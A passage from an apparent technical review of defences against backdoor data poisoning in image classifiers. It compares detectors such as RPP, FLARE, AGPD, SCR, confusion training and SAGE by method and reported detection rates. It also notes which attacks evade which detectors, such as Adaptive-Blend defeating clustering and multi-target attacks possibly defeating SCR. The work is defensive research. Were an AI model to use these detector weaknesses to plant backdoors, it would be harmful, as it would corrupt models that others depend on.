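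The detection results do not depend on the certificate. RPP found 94.9% of the poisoned images on average, and 99.7% in a BadNets test with a deliberately weak trigger and a 10% poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, however, RPP adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise hides most of the picture, and RPP may have the same ambiguity as MSPC. A poisoned image could keep its label simply because the network assigns noise to the target class.

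### Clusters and gradients inside the network

FLARE (2025) goes back to clustering, but it collects unusual activations from all the hidden layers instead of only the last one. It splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one, without using any clean data. When Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it found at least 88% of the poisoned images in five attacks and at most 7% in the other seven. Han and colleagues found that it suppressed four clean-label backdoors, but the networks trained on the remaining data were only 46% to 55% accurate, evidently because FLARE had deleted much of the clean data.

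AGPD, from *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses gradients rather than activations. It computes how the score for an image's label would change with each feature in a layer. Poisoned and clean images in the target class may have similar features, but the images themselves are very different, and their gradients tend to point in different directions.

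The method first looks for a class whose gradient directions are unusually spread out. Within that class, it takes a known clean image as a reference and finds the image whose gradient points furthest away from the reference's. If $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_{\text{far}}$ are the angles between another image's gradient and these two, its closeness to the clean reference is

$$s=\frac{1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}}{(1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}})+(1-\cos\theta_{\text{ref}})}$$

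AGPD removes images with $s$ below 0.05, finds a new furthest image and repeats until the class is empty. It then flags the images removed before the round where the scores changed least.

With ten clean images per class, AGPD averaged a TPR of 96.7% and an FPR of 0.2% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. It also handled attacks with several target classes. But Yang and colleagues got an average TPR of only 71%, and for three clean-label attacks it was zero. This all-or-nothing pattern would be expected if AGPD picks the wrong class in its first step. Yuan and colleagues also found that the standard version of AGPD detected none of the poisoned images in a weak clean-label version of Blend, while a version that used 200 distant images instead of one detected 99.5%, with an FPR of 11%.

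### SCR

SCR, from Yang and colleagues, assumes that the features of a clean image resemble some mixture of the features of other clean images from its class. For each training image with features $h_i$, it finds the best mixture of the 30 clean reference images $h_j^r$:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\|^2+\lambda\|\alpha_i\|^2,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

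What the mixture cannot reproduce is the residual $r_i$. An unusual but clean image can also have a large residual, so SCR looks for a shift that many images of the class have in common. It models the residuals of each class as two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift $u$:

$$p(r)=(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(r;0,I)+\pi\,\mathcal N(r;u,I)$$

A share $\pi$ of the images belongs to the shifted group. Expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure, estimates each image's probability of belonging to that group, uses these probabilities to update $u$ and $\pi$, and repeats. MSPC similarly alternates between marking images and refitting the mask, but its two steps do not share an objective. Both steps of expectation-maximisation work on the likelihood of the residuals, and neither can lower it. MSPC lacks this kind of guarantee, although expectation-maximisation can still settle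 on a poor solution.

SCR then keeps only the classes whose shift is unusually strong and flags images with a large residual in the direction of the shift. The clean references determine the cut-off. Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly with 1% or 5% poison. The average FPR was 2.0% on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet. When the three datasets contained no poison, SCR flagged nothing.

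In ablation tests, replacing the individual mixtures with the average of the clean references lowered the average TPR from more than 99.5% on each dataset to 91%, 77% and 44%. Removing the selection of suspicious classes raised the FPR to between 47% and 63%. That selection relies on one class standing out, so an attack that targets many classes could defeat it.

The false flags on CIFAR-10 are also more concentrated than an FPR of 2% suggests. If SCR selects only the target class, as in the example Yang and colleagues illustrate, all of the roughly 1,000 false flags fall on a class with about 5,000 clean images. The retrained networks classified 93.0% of that class correctly, compared with 95.3% after removing only the poisoned images. This loss is noticeable but far smaller than losing the whole class, as MSPC appears to do in some runs.

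SCR needs more clean data as the number of classes grows. Thirty images per class means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

### Deliberate mislabelling and confirmed poison

Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues published in 2023, trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random wrong labels, and keeps changing those labels. This prevents the network from learning the ordinary connection between images and labels, but it can still learn the trigger, because the mislabelled images do not contain it. The suspicious training images are therefore those whose given labels the network still predicts.

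Yuan and colleagues gave the method 2,000 clean images, and it found 92% to 100% of the poisoned images in four attacks on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of at most 1.4%. Yang and colleagues gave it 300 clean images, and it found more than 80% of the poisoned images in each of ten attacks but none in the other two, one of which was Adaptive-Blend. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the amount of clean data.

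SAGE uses a few examples of the poison itself. Han and colleagues assume that an expert has examined some of the training images and confirmed two clean ones per class and two poisoned ones, so 22 in all for CIFAR-10. A network trained on another dataset measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between training image $i$ and each confirmed image $j$. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is a weighted vote:

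$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ determines how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE deletes every image with a value of at least 0.5. The method fits no parameters to the 22 examples, so it cannot overfit them.

Against the attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. It was less effective against backdoors. Narcissus still succeeded on 13% of triggered images after cleaning, and three other clean-label attacks succeeded on 27% to 46%. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the backdoor samples SAGE found.

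A defender needs confirmed poisoned samples before using SAGE, which another detector could help to find. For example, about 40% of the images that MSPC flags for BadNets on CIFAR-10 are poisoned, so an expert who inspected a handful of them would probably find two. Finding poisoned samples this way would be harder for clean-label attacks, where the expert may need to do more than look at the image.

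### Tests under the same conditions

No published test covers all five methods in the first table. Lin and colleagues came closest, running MSPC, ASSET and several single-level detectors against the same ten attacks on the same networks. The next table gives their average TPR and FPR on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, along with results from two other groups that used twelve attacks each. "Parameter scaling" in the table refers to IBD-PSC, the method of Hou and colleagues.

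| Detector | Lin and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSPC | 85.6% / 19.0% | – | – |
| ASSET | 81.5% / 14.4% | 20.3% / 34.6% | – |
| Confusion training | 83.3% / 10.0% | 96.9% / 0.4%* | 80.3% / 2.8% |
| Parameter scaling | 91.3% / 9.9% | 95.3% / 11.2%* | – |
| AGPD | – | 96.7% / 0.2% | 71.2% / 4.1% |
| PSBD | – | – | 74.1% / 19.9% |
| FLARE | – | – | 41.3% / 10.3% |
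| RPP | 94.9% / 9.1% | – | – |
| SCR | – | – | 99.7% / 2.0% |

*Four attacks only.

In the test by Lin and colleagues, MSPC found slightly more of the poisoned images than confusion training but flagged almost twice as many clean ones. RPP and parameter scaling did better than MSPC on both measures but, unlike MSPC, they use clean images.

Each group also found that its own method worked best, and the results for other methods vary greatly from one test to the next. Yuan and colleagues tested ASSET with 100 clean images, rather than the 1,000 its inventors used, and with a slightly different network. When they switched to the recommended network, the TPR for BadNets rose from 3% to 91%, but it was still only 2% for WaNet. In their tests, ASSET took 206 minutes to run and AGPD took five.

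The studies also used different versions of the attacks. Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to defeat activation clustering, and measured a detection rate of zero. Lin and colleagues later found that activation clustering detected 88% of the Adaptive-Blend images. Their version was probably easier to detect, perhaps because it contained more poison. This matters for MSPC because its clearest advantage over older detectors was its result on the original attack.

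Averages can hide a method's strength against a particular attack. ASSET found 92% of the Narcissus images in the test by Lin and colleagues, with an FPR of 4.3%, while confusion training found 22%. RPP and MSPC had FPRs of 20% and 24% for this attack. When one class was 200 times as large as each of the others, confusion training found no poisoned images in any of the ten attacks, and the average TPR fell to 17% for MSPC and 59% for RPP.

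SCR has the best results in the table, but nobody has compared it with the bi-level methods. Yang and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors, but not with MSPC, Meta-Sift, ASSET or ASD. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Pal and colleagues, who mostly used 10% poison and different attacks.

### The case for each approach

The best reason to use the bi-level methods is that they can start with only the suspect data. Most of the newer single-level detectors also set their thresholds automatically, but they use clean images to do so. FLARE needs no clean images, but it missed most of the poisoned samples in seven of twelve attacks. A defender with no trusted data therefore has few alternatives to MSPC, even though MSPC wrongly flags many clean images as poisoned.

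Not needing clean images is a bigger advantage when even a few are hard to get. AGPD detected more than 90% of the poisoned images in many of its tests with just one clean image per class. A defender can take ten new pictures if the dataset contains ordinary photographs, but may be unable to get new images of rare medical conditions, and checking existing samples by hand is unreliable.

The simpler detectors mostly produce fewer false flags, and their failures are easier to diagnose. If AGPD selects the wrong class, for instance, the defender can examine that step separately. RPP's expected FPR of 5.9% can be compared with the measured rate, which is higher and points to a problem with the clean reference images. MSPC's equations don't allow such a check, because solving them exactly would not give the split the defender wants. If MSPC flags whichever class the network assigns to heavily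 masked images, it would probably also flag about a tenth of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

The two approaches can also be combined by using Meta-Sift to select the clean images for a single-level detector. But even when its selections contain no poison, they are probably mostly easy images, whose predictions change little under noise. RPP would then set its threshold too low and miss more of the poison. SCR might instead flag unusual clean images as poisoned, since a mixture of easy images may be unable to reproduce them. Lin and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all took their reference images from data known to be clean, so their results do not show how well the combination would work.
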